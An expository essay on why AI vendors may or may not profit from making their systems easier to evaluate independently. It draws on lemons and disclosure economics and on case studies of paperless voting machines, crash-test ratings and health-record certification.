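# Market incentives for AI developers to build systems that are easier to evaluate independently

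## What makes an AI system easy to evaluate, and when sellers gain from it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems are much easier for outsiders to test than others. An employer might be choosing between two equally priced products that rank job applications. On a sample of the employer's old applications, both agree with its recruiters about equally often. The first vendor lets outside researchers run thousands of invented applications through its product and publish what they find, announces every change to the underlying model, and keeps a record of each ranking. The second offers a demonstration and a brochure, and its contract forbids customers to publish test results. The employer has the same performance figure for both products, but the first is the only one anyone can test to see whether it marks down applicants over fifty or handles two-column CVs badly.

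Making an AI system testable takes extra work, and whether the vendor earns anything for it depends on what buyers notice, believe and will pay for. A government can order companies to open their systems to testing. Companies may also build testable systems without being ordered to, if users, corporate buyers, public agencies, insurers and investors reward them enough. Economists have studied versions of this problem since 1970, mostly for used cars, hospitals and bonds, and have found that the reward depends on a few conditions that may or may not hold for AI.

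### Independent evaluation and evaluability

Independent evaluation means testing or review of a system by people whom its developer neither employs nor controls. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a looser definition, counting assessors as third parties if they are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That definition is too loose for studying commercial incentives, because it could include a colleague from another department whose salary is paid from the same sales. Independent evaluation can be informal, such as a researcher's weekend experiment, or it can be an audit, which is a structured check of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated standards, usually with access to information that the public lacks. Assurance is a broader term for evidence, usually from a third party, that a claim about a system or company is true.

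The developer builds a model, the vendor sells a product that often runs on another company's model, and the deployer uses the product. In the hiring example, the employer is the deployer, and the vendor may well rent its language model from a developer the employer has never dealt with. An evaluator may need something from all three.

Evaluability is how cheaply and reliably an independent evaluator can find out what a system does and how it fails. It depends largely on the system's design. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly describes the related idea of auditability as depending on a system's design features and the technical and organisational processes around it. An evaluable design is any choice in building, documenting or releasing a system that raises its evaluability.

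Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, give the word a broader sense: the capability of a system to produce, and keep renewing, evidence good enough for confident decisions about running and funding it. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence that evidence E lends to a decision D, say the decision to deploy, and τ(D) for the bar which that decision has to clear. The bar is high where lives are at stake and lower for a minor feature. An organisation should go ahead only if

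Conf(D | E) > τ(D).

Conf is similar to a court's standard of proof, not the probability that the product is good. The formula describes the employer's predicament exactly, because two products with identical scores can fall on opposite sides of the threshold when one comes with better evidence. Srivastava and Sah leave open how to estimate Conf, so the formula can't be used on its own to measure anything.

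### Five ingredients

An evaluator needs access to the system. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough for a standard discrimination test on the ranking software, in which the evaluator submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age and compares the ranks. White-box access also lets the evaluator inspect the model's internals, which can reveal behaviour that the chosen inputs never triggered. Srivastava and Sah cite their own theoretical work on safety properties that black-box observation alone may never confirm or rule out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits, and that developers decide who gets access and in what form.

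Evaluators also need stable versions, because a test result describes only the version they tested. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, nobody can say how much of February's findings still applies unless dated versions stay available for retesting. Some commercial terms, however, let vendors change their services. Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, can do so at its sole discretion under its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026). It promises reasonable efforts to warn of a material degradation, but guarantees neither quality nor stability unless an individual order includes such a guarantee. Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), for a service that generates images and video, also allow changes at any time, but these affect only orders placed or renewed afterwards. Researchers who place no order lack the leverage that a large customer can use to negotiate a fixed version.

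Usable records matter because much of the evidence about a system arises in use and is lost if nobody keeps it. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that install the same diagnostic model and both observe 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with and without it. It also logs every case in which a clinician overrules the model, watches for drift and keeps a trail that an outsider can verify. The other let clinicians use the model wherever they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision. The developer did the same work in both cases, so a good part of what makes a system easy to evaluate depends on the deployer. Records also have to be kept from early on, because a hospital that logged nothing cannot later recover the evidence needed to judge whether a failure would have happened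 without the model.

Systems also differ in how readable their behaviour is, meaning how well an evaluator can see why a system did what it did. If software gives an application 71 points without explanation, an evaluator learns little from the score. If it also shows which factors it counted and how much weight each had, the evaluator can spot that it has been rewarding a postcode. Some models are simple enough for people to follow their workings directly, though they are often less accurate. With other models, the evaluator depends on the system's own explanations, which help only if they give the reasons that actually produced the score.

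Finally, evaluators need permission to test and to publish, which a vendor can grant without any engineering work. Drawing on earlier research, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a safe harbour, a legal shield for evaluators. The best-known restriction on publishing is more than forty years old and comes from database software. David DeWitt recounted its origin to Dyck (2002) for *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*. In 1982, as an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, DeWitt devised a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems, with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. They ran it on several databases and published the results, which showed that Oracle's product was very slow. Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, called DeWitt's department chair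 and told him to fire DeWitt. The university did not fire him, but a ban on publishing test results soon spread through the industry's licences. DeWitt said two decades later that IBM still did not have one.

Lawyers and engineers call this the DeWitt clause. *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), from the data-software company Databricks, calls it a main reason published comparisons so often leave the products anonymous. Databricks gave up its own clause, and Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that the database company PlanetScale used to have one too. Companies that expect to do well in comparisons have good reason to allow them, so these reversals are better evidence of the sellers' confidence than of a general change in attitude.

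Some AI contracts now include the same clause. Cognition's terms forbid customers to publish benchmarks or performance information. Luma AI's terms do the same and also ban any security or vulnerability testing. Pond5, a marketplace for stock footage, requires written permission in its *Video AI Terms of Service* before anyone discloses benchmarking results to third parties. It is hard to say how common such clauses are. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 tools, but it covered copyright, disputes and changes to the terms rather than benchmarking. It found that the overwhelming majority of providers can change their terms whenever they like, so permission to publish may last only until the next revision.

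If buyers are banned from publishing their test results, each can still run its own tests but cannot see the others' findings, so every buyer must pay to run the same test or go without.

### What evaluability does not guarantee

Whether an AI system is easy to evaluate is a separate question from whether it is good. A pharmacy's chatbot might never recommend a dangerous dose, but nobody can confirm this if its vendor allows no outside testing and keeps no logs. A freely downloadable model that writes working ransomware for anyone who asks is dangerous, and a tester could establish that in an afternoon. Srivastava and Sah make the same distinction. A system is evaluable if there is enough evidence to judge it, even if the judgement is unfavourable.

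Transparency, meaning what a company tells the public, also differs from evaluability. A company can publish two hundred pages about its principles and test results without letting anyone rerun any of the tests. If a company publishes nothing but gives a government laboratory full access under a confidentiality agreement, its system is highly evaluable, at least by that laboratory.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, makes some parts of evaluation easier but not all. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, inspect it and keep an unchanging copy. But if the developer keeps the training data secret and the model scores 90% on a published mathematics test, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it solved the problems or had already seen the answers in training. The presence of test material in training data is called contamination, and *The Benchmark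 Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes it as pervasive across evaluation suites. A closed model whose developer lets an auditor search the training data is easier to check for contamination than an open model whose training data is secret.

### Credence goods and lemons

The employer could ignore all of this if it could judge the software by using it, as a diner can judge a restaurant by eating there once. But buyers cannot judge the quality of some products well even after using them. These are called credence goods, and Creane, Jeitschko and Sim refer to a 1973 article by Darby and Karni for the fuller definition. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, mentions a car owner who has to work out why the brakes wore down early. The problem is severe for ranking software because the employer sees how the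 people it hired turn out but never how the people it rejected would have done, so it cannot see the software's worst mistakes.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers know only the average. Its example is used cars, of which the bad ones are called lemons. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times as much. Every car ought to be sold, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But at any price p up to 2, only the owners of cars worth p or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold at any price. This is called adverse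 selection. A price that reflects average quality drives away sellers of better goods, which lowers the average and therefore the price buyers will pay.

The owner of a good used car can keep driving it, but a software vendor has little use for an unsold licence and will accept a poor price over none. The market for ranking software therefore need not disappear, though good vendors lose the premium for quality. Akerlof argued that when buyers judge by an average, the return to good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group and hardly at all to the one who supplied it. A careful vendor improves the reputation of all hiring software, including its rival's sealed system.

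*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a simulated AI market, and they did not behave quite as in Akerlof's market. In each round, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. With no information about quality, they used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. When shown each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, they avoided lemons at a high rate. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, although it shrank where lemons dominated. But participants did not delegate more tasks. Even when they saw both accuracy and data quality, participants in the market with the most lemons delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were 90%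 accurate, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. Evidence of quality therefore moved customers away from bad systems, which helps sellers of good ones, but it did not enlarge the market.

A seller could offer a guarantee in place of evidence. Dranove and Jin observe that warranties are usual for cars and televisions but uncommon for professional services, whose customers struggle to judge quality even afterwards. Generative AI resembles professional services in this respect. A substantial majority of the terms that Newman and Sawicki read disclaim the provider's warranties and tightly cap damages. Large customers sometimes get more protection. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that some AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. Cognition gives its customers especially little protection. They get almost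 no warranty, must judge for themselves whether an output suits their purpose, and may not publish what they learn about performance.

### The disclosure model

In Akerlof's market, sellers cannot prove their quality, and bad products pull down the price of good ones. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, analyzed what happens when sellers know their own quality and can prove it at no cost. Dranove and Jin explain that the best seller discloses to avoid being taken for average. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, which gives the next best seller a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is left. Economists call this process unraveling. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, a set of lecture notes by Autor (2004), treats this result as a rough inverse of Akerlof's, since credible proof lets good products pull down the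 price of bad ones.

Proving quality usually costs money, and when it does, only sellers above some threshold of quality will pay for it. To see where the threshold falls, suppose many vendors sell ranking software, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100 and measured by what a licence is worth to a buyer. A buyer who knows that a product has quality 70 pays 70, and a buyer who knows nothing about its quality pays the average, 50. Extra licences cost nothing to make. An independent evaluator charges c per licence sold to establish a product's quality and publish it.

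Call the threshold t. Vendors above t seek evaluation and vendors below it do not. Buyers expect an unevaluated product to have the average quality of the range from 0 to t, which is t/2, and they pay that. A vendor exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

When the cost of evaluation, c, is 10, the threshold is 20 and 80% of vendors seek evaluation. When c reaches 50, the threshold is 100 and none do. At c = 10, the unraveling starts with every product selling for 50, so vendors whose products are worth more than 60 gain by paying 10 to reveal it. The remaining products are worth 30 on average, so evaluation becomes worthwhile for vendors above 40. The average then falls to 20, and vendors above 30 seek evaluation too. The steps get smaller, and the threshold settles at 20.

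All of this depends on buyers who read evaluations and think badly of silence. Suppose that only a quarter of buyers do so, while the others never look and always pay 50. Each vendor sells a quarter of its licences to readers, at a price that reflects what they know, and three quarters to the rest. At the threshold,

0.25t + 0.75 × 50 − c = 0.25 × (t/2) + 0.75 × 50.

The payments from inattentive buyers cancel, which leaves 0.25 × (t/2) = c, or t = 2c/0.25 = 8c. With c at 10, the threshold rises to 80 and only 20% of vendors seek evaluation, because they pay for it on every licence but earn from it on only one in four.

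Now let that same quarter of buyers refuse unevaluated products outright, as public agencies with a purchasing rule might. A vendor without an evaluation loses those sales altogether:

0.25t + 0.75 × 50 − c = 0.75 × 50, so t = c/0.25 = 4c.

Suppose interested buyers refuse to buy from unevaluated vendors, instead of just being sceptical of them. With c at 10, the threshold is then 40, and 60% of vendors seek evaluation, up from 20% with the same number of interested buyers. More vendors seek evaluation because sceptical buyers would still have paid them something without it, while buyers who refuse pay nothing.

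| Share of vendors that seek evaluation | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers read evaluations | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| A quarter read them, the rest always pay 50 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| A quarter refuse unevaluated products, the rest always pay 50 | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Buyers may refuse unevaluated goods even when no rule requires them to. In Autor's version, the goods are paintings, and their owners would rather keep a painting than sell it at a low price. Buyers have good reason to avoid every unappraised painting, as in Akerlof's car market. If an appraisal costs $5,000, every owner who values a painting at $10,000 or more pays to have it appraised.

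Experimental evidence suggests that actual buyers may not distrust silence enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information played a simple game against people without it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least until they had repeated feedback. The informed players' beliefs about how their opponents would act were accurate on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible choice. An employer that trusts a brochure and never wonders about the missing test results is among the inattentive three quarters.

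Competition between vendors does not reliably lead them to disclose quality either. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) found that when disclosure is costly, two competing sellers set a higher quality threshold for disclosing than a cartel would. Dranove and Jin describe a related result in which two rivals may both choose not to disclose even though disclosure is free, because disclosing could intensify price competition.

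In the model, sellers also know the quality of their products completely, and quality is measured on a single scale. AI developers often lack this knowledge and learn of some failures only after customers run into them. A company that must publish everything it finds may therefore prefer to investigate less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose everything it found.

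In the worked example with c at 10 and attentive buyers, the average price of a licence is 50 whether or not any vendor has its product evaluated, but vendors spend an average of 8 per licence on evaluation. Evaluation therefore moves money from worse vendors to better ones and uses some of it up. Any gain to society has to come from effects that the example leaves out, such as buyers finding products that suit them, vendors improving their products or bad products leaving the market. Those gains can be large, but they are not automatic. Creane and colleagues show that certification can reduce overall welfare when it is costly or quite inaccurate.

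### Who gains when evaluation gets cheaper

Design features that make a system easier to evaluate, such as logs in a standard format, dated versions and a testing account, lower c by saving the evaluator time. The saving matters more when fewer buyers read the results. In the table, cutting the cost from 10 to 5 raises the share of vendors that seek evaluation from 80% to 90% if every buyer reads the results, and from 20% to 60% if only a quarter do.

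A single vendor will spend no more on an evaluable design than it gains from the design itself. In the market where a quarter of buyers read evaluations and the cost of evaluation, c, is 10 per licence, those buyers pay 40 for an unevaluated product. Evaluation would therefore bring a vendor with quality 70 an extra 30 on a quarter of its licences, or an average of 7.5 per licence, which does not cover the cost. If an evaluable design cut this vendor's own evaluation cost to 5, evaluation would leave it 2.5 ahead on each licence, so it would spend at most 2.5 per licence on the design. It would reject a design that cost 4 per licence, even if researchers, regulators and future customers would together gain much more than that.

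Sellers often gain from making a system easy to evaluate, but some of the benefit goes to others. Evaluators who have built a test for one vendor's logs can reuse it on a competitor's, and the public learns how such software tends to fail. When a university or government pays for the evaluation, it also gets the direct saving. Esposito and Zhang have formalised this problem for benchmark makers, and their reasoning also applies to AI vendors. Let V be the value to society of valid evaluation, which rises with the producer's investment, and let α be the share of V that the producer captures. Society benefits from more investment until an extra dollar adds only a dollar of value, but the producer stops when α times the added value falls to a dollar. If α is one fifth, the producer rejects every improvement that would return less than five dollars of public value per dollar spent. Nobody has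 measured α for evaluable design, so the size of the shortfall is unknown, but there is little doubt that vendors invest too little. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* likewise puts current demand for independent assurance below its value.

### When evaluability pays

Five conditions have to hold together before a seller profits from making its system easier to evaluate.

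1. Buyers care about evaluation. They take good evidence as a reason to buy and its absence as a reason to pay less or go elsewhere.
2. They can see the results, in time for the decision and in a form that they understand. A DeWitt clause is enough to defeat this condition.
3. They can trust the results. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and Dranove and Jin discuss how this may tempt an agency into generosity. If sellers shop around and publish only the ratings they like, the published ratings can mislead even when every agency is honest.
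4. They pay more than evaluability costs. The seller has to recover both the price of the evaluation and the price of the design that made it possible, including any loss of performance.
5. Sellers cannot cheaply fake good results. Designing for the test means improving a score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. Some hospitals responded to public report cards by avoiding the sickest patients, which did wonders for their figures.

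Failure on any one of the five can cancel the benefit of the other four. For example, if a score is trusted and widely read but easy to inflate, vendors gain by inflating it.

Even where all five conditions hold, buyers pay only for quality that affects them. Tomei and colleagues suggest that a company might value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for how much that return varies. Their formula counts only the company's own return, so it leaves out harm to anyone else unless somebody deliberately includes it. They argue for governing AI through insurance, auditing, procurement (an organisation's formal process for choosing and buying products) and investors' due diligence, but do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. In the hiring example, the applicants have the most to lose, but they are not the buyers. Suppose an evaluation shows that one product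 wrongly turns away older applicants, at a cost of 30 per licence to them and 2 to the employer in missed talent. A rival product without the fault is then worth 2 more to the employer, so its vendor can charge at most 2 for proving the difference, unless a court or a legislature makes the employer responsible for the applicants' loss of 30.

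## Voting machines, crash tests and health records: earlier markets for checkable products

American voters are in a similar position to the job applicants. They suffer if a voting machine miscounts, but county and state officials choose the machines and pay for them. In the 2000s many of those officials bought machines whose results nobody could check after an election. Replacing nearly all of them took about twenty years, a series of state laws and several hundred million dollars of federal money. Makers of crash-tested cars and certified health record systems also came to gain from passing outside checks, though in one of these markets a seller gained even though its product lacked what the check was meant to confirm.

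### Why nobody can check a paperless voting machine

A direct-recording electronic machine takes votes through a touchscreen, buttons or dials and stores them directly in computer memory. Some models also print each voter's choices, but on paperless models the memory holds the only record. Suppose 1,000 people vote on paperless machines, 500 for each of two candidates, and a software fault gives 30 of one candidate's votes to the other. The machines report 530 to 470, and a recount gives the same result because it reads the same memory. Officials cannot check the result with voters because the ballot is secret. Officials in every state test equipment before every election, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026), but these tests can miss a fault that appears only during voting, or malicious code written to stay inactive until then.

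The machines may have counted every vote correctly for years. A correct count and a wrong one would have left the same evidence.

These machines lack what Rivest and Wack (2006) called software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can never lead to "an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The software may have bugs or be hacked without anyone noticing, as long as officials have some way of finding out that the result is wrong. In *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) says that paper ballots counted by a scanner meet this definition, as do some cryptographic systems.

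Paper ballots make it possible to check an electronic count with little work. Suppose the software has misrecorded one ballot in twenty, and officials draw 100 paper ballots at random and compare each with its electronic record. The chance of finding at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and it is practically the same whether the county has 50,000 ballots or five million. Paper makes a bad count easier to detect if someone does the comparison, though it doesn't make the count itself more accurate.

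### How the market moved back to paper

Federal policy had helped put the paperless machines in polling places. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 gave every polling place until 2006 to provide equipment that disabled voters could use. Verified Voting's *Preparing for 2024* (2023) recounts that many jurisdictions responded by buying direct-recording machines, most of them without printers. Officials were buying the machines for accessibility, so sellers had little reason to add a way to check the recorded votes.

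In July 2003, computer scientists from Johns Hopkins and Rice universities published a security analysis of what appeared to be a major vendor's voting software, and it drew wide attention to the danger of tampering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)*. Buyers barely responded, and jurisdictions' use of paperless machines fell by only 3% between 2008 and 2016, according to figures from the federal Election Assistance Commission. New Jersey required a paper trail from 2009, but many of its counties still had paperless machines in 2022, purportedly because they couldn't afford to replace them, the Brennan Center and Verified Voting reported.

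This changed after Russia targeted election systems across the country in the 2016 election, and officials and the public began to take the old warnings seriously. Virginia withdrew its approval of its remaining paperless machines. Congress gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018 and another $425 million in 2020. A federal court in Georgia acknowledged the experts' view that paperless machines were not secure enough. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, then warned eight other states in its *Letters Urging States to Secure, Replace Paperless DRE Voting Machines* that they might be sued. Indiana, Mississippi and Tennessee passed laws with deadlines in 2024, and Texas set one for 2026.

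The Brennan Center estimated that about a quarter of voters lived in places with paperless equipment in 2014. Among registered voters, the share was 22.4% in 2016, and Brennan Center and Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024* projected 1.4% for the 2024 election. Marketplace's *Voting precincts are steadily moving away from paperless machines* (2024) gives 9% for 2020, so more than half of the decline came within four years of Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Bipartisan Policy Center labels 4% of voters as paperless for 2026, probably because it classifies equipment differently rather than because paperless voting has increased. Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term 'Paper Ballots'* also puts 4% of registered voters outside the paper-ballot group, but it counts only 1.3% as having no paper record in 2024. The rest would be using machines that print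 a record but count the electronic vote.

Buyers' preferences explain much of the use of hand-marked ballots before 2016. Around 70% of registered voters already lived in places that used them, though no federal law required it. Some of those counties may have valued a count they could check, and others may have chosen hand-marked ballots because they cost less.

The remaining quarter moved mainly because of laws, lawsuits and grants. Many counties would not buy new equipment until a state ordered them to or somebody else paid, even though Brennan Center and Verified Voting estimated the cost at only $8,500 per precinct ($5,000 for a scanner and $3,500 for a machine that helps disabled voters mark a paper ballot). The age of the old machines was another reason to replace them. Louisiana law requires paper ballots, but KATC's *New Louisiana Voting Machines Will Cost $100 Million* reports that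 when Secretary of State Nancy Landry asked legislators for the last $25 million of a $100 million replacement, she also told them that nobody made parts for the old machines any more.

Nevada offers clearer evidence of a preference for paper ballots. Its touchscreens already printed a receipt-sized record, and in 2026 the state moved to full-size paper ballots. A county spokesperson told KUNR that the change was made partly because people preferred them (*For voters, Nevada's new in person process will look like the old*, 2026). Officials also had their own reason to switch, since the new system gave them fewer memory cards to process on election night.

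Requiring paper ballots does not guarantee that voters can check them. The ExpressVote XL voting machine prints a ballot behind glass, with bar codes encoding the voter's choices above a list of names. In Suffolk County, New York, in 2026, the machine hid the most important part of the ballot from the voter. This was the third kind of printing failure in this model since 2019, according to CITP Blog's *ExpressVote XL again fails to be voter-verifiable* (2026). If voters cannot compare the printout with what they chose, a later hand count can only establish what the machine printed.

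Georgia's scanners count votes from a QR code that voters cannot read, although officials also check the printed text and audit samples by hand. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (2026) reports that legislators banned counting from QR codes as of July 2026, then postponed the ban to 2028 after finding no replacement.

Voting machines met the five conditions only after governments made officials care about paper records (the first condition) and helped them pay for those records (the fourth). The results of a hand count are public, and people can trust them more readily than a vendor's word because the counters do not work for the vendor. The fifth condition is less securely met, because a vendor can comply with a paper requirement by producing records that voters cannot properly inspect, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

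### Crash tests: a rating that buyers notice

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit founded by American insurers' associations in 1959, began rating cars in frontal crashes in 1995. Anyone can buy a car and crash it into a barrier, which gives the institute an advantage that most evaluators of AI lack. It grades each test good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives the best cars a Top Safety Pick award. Insurers save money when fewer people are hurt, so they have a reason to pay for tests that no single car buyer would fund.

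In 2012 the institute added the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The Volvo S60 did well. Dealers that reported figures sold 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, according to the institute's *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, describes a similar survey of 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships, after the Subaru Forester had won the top award and the Jeep Patriot had received the lowest rating. Forester sales rose 14% and Patriot sales fell 2%, according to the institute's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*. The institute's president concluded that "safety sells", but the small drop in Patriot sales suggests that a poor rating did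 little to deter buyers. All these figures are weak evidence, because they come from dealers' reports over a few weeks, with no comparison group.

Safe cars may sell well because they are good in other respects, so comparing the sales of award winners and losers proves little about the award's effect. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race*, isolated that effect better by using changes in the institute's criteria, which mean that a car with a given set of test results can qualify one year and not another. Holding test results constant in data on new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, they found that the award raised demand for a model by about 11%, enough to lift an average market share from 0.6% to 0.66%. Criteria from earlier years had no significant effect, which is consistent with buyers responding to the current award. Some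 of the 11% comes from manufacturers and dealers advertising their winners, but that hardly matters to a company deciding whether to strengthen a car.

Buyers seem to rely mostly on the badge. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine*, analysed US sales from 2013 to 2017 and found no sign that buyers combined the detailed scores for themselves. The badge can mislead them because a car that just passes every threshold gets one, while a car that is excellent in most tests but weak in one may not. In their simulation, replacing the badge with a continuous safety score cut driver deaths by 7.4% if prices stayed the same and by 5.2% if manufacturers adjusted them. Giving the same number of badges to the cars that were safest overall cut deaths by 3.8%.

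Carmakers also changed their designs. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives* (2014) examined the start of IIHS's frontal ratings in 1995. IIHS had announced the ratings in advance, and manufacturers redesigned unusually many models that year. Newer designs did no better in the test than older ones until 1995, after which results improved steadily. Drivers' death rates in severe head-on crashes followed the same pattern. The trend after 1995 implies a 10% fall in such deaths by 2011, a fifth of the actual fall, though other changes in car design may account for part of that 10%. The small overlap test had a quicker effect. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had altered the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

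Some carmakers had strengthened only the driver's side, which the institute's test struck because every car has a driver. In 2016 engineers took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating there. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor, with the barrier pushing up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side. The institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was quicker. An older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier, had not led to the same imbalance. Countries that drive on the left ran that test on the other side, so a car built for the world market had to be strong on both.

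Ford made a similar choice between versions of one truck. The institute usually tests the best-selling version, and Ford reinforced the frame of its 2015 F-150 crew cab but not that of the extended cab. When the institute unexpectedly tested both, the crew cab rated good and the extended cab marginal, with its steering column pushed nearly eight inches towards the driver (IIHS, 2015). Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it had started with the crew cab, which made up 83% of retail sales. That order was sensible, and the institute's usual testing practice also rewarded it. Ford reinforced the extended cab the following year, according to Consumer Reports' *Ford F-150 Tops Latest Pickup Truck Crash Tests*.

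The institute responded by adding a passenger-side version of the test in 2017, and none of the first midsize cars it tested had a poor or marginal structure on that side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Its roof-strength test already picked the side at random, so a maker had to reinforce both, as Mays explains in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*.

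Crash ratings meet the first four conditions better than voting machines did, and mostly without a mandate. Buyers care, the badge is easy to see, carmakers do not choose the tester, and an 11% gain in demand can pay for a lot of structural reinforcement. The fifth condition holds in part. The drivers Ford and Toyota protected were safer, so the companies did not fake anything. In frontal crashes, drivers of cars rated good in the small overlap test are 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says Small Overlap Front Crash Rating Program Saving Lives* (2023).

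Crash ratings do less for people outside the car. Duong and Scott estimate that each extra 1,000 pounds on one car raises the risk of a death in the car it hits by about 31%. The frontal ratings ignore weight. Including weight would tell buyers more about their own safety, but it would also push them towards heavier cars that endanger everyone else.

### Health records: sixteen drug codes

The US government created demand for certified health-record software by paying for its use. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, a doctor who used a certified system in specified ways could receive up to $44,000 over five years through Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to doctors who did not. Doctors who used uncertified software could not get the subsidy, so certification was close to a condition of doing business for vendors.

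In *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared hospitals that were eligible for HITECH payments with hospitals that were not. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose only from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

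To get the certificate, vendors had to pass tests run by approved private bodies, which the vendors chose and paid. The software had to handle standardised drug codes, so that a prescription would mean the same thing in another system. The US Department of Justice alleged that eClinicalWorks, a large vendor, had typed the sixteen codes needed for the test directly into its program instead of building software that could look up any code in a complete database. The department also alleged that the software did not accurately log users' actions, did not always check reliably for dangerous drug interactions, and did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to a competitor's product. In 2017 the company and several of its employees settled for $155 million without admitting liability.

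The case began when Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The certifiers had not uncovered the problem. Delaney's share was about $30 million.

Here the first, second and fourth conditions held almost perfectly. Doctors wanted the certificate, could see whether a product had it, and had public money to pay for it. These incentives made cheating more valuable, and cheating was easy because the test was predictable. Suppose the tester had instead drawn sixteen codes at random from a full database of 10,000. The chance that any of them would be among the sixteen typed into the program is about 2.5%, so the company would have had to build the lookup to pass.

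### What carries over to AI

Random testing should work even better for AI than for cars, because a crash test destroys a car, while an extra query to a model costs little. If a vendor of software that ranks applications does not know which ones an evaluator will invent, it has to make the software work on applications in general. Tying money to certification would also create demand for evaluation, as it did among hospitals, but it would reward certification whether or not the test was any good.

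Software independence applies only partly to AI systems. An AI system's own record of what it did has the same weakness as a paperless voting machine's memory, and a deployer can avoid this by keeping its own record of inputs and outputs. But a paper ballot also provides the right answer, since it shows how the person voted. A deployer's log of job applications and the ranks the software gave them doesn't show how the applicants should have been ranked.

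The problem of the untested side is much worse for general-purpose AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) contrast cars and aeroplanes, which do fairly specific jobs, with advanced AI, which companies are putting into many sectors at once. In the years that Duong and Scott studied, the institute used eight tests for its award, and carmakers still neglected places that it did not check. Nobody could list the uses of a general model as completely as the ways a car can hit something. The uses of software that only ranks applications would be much easier to list.

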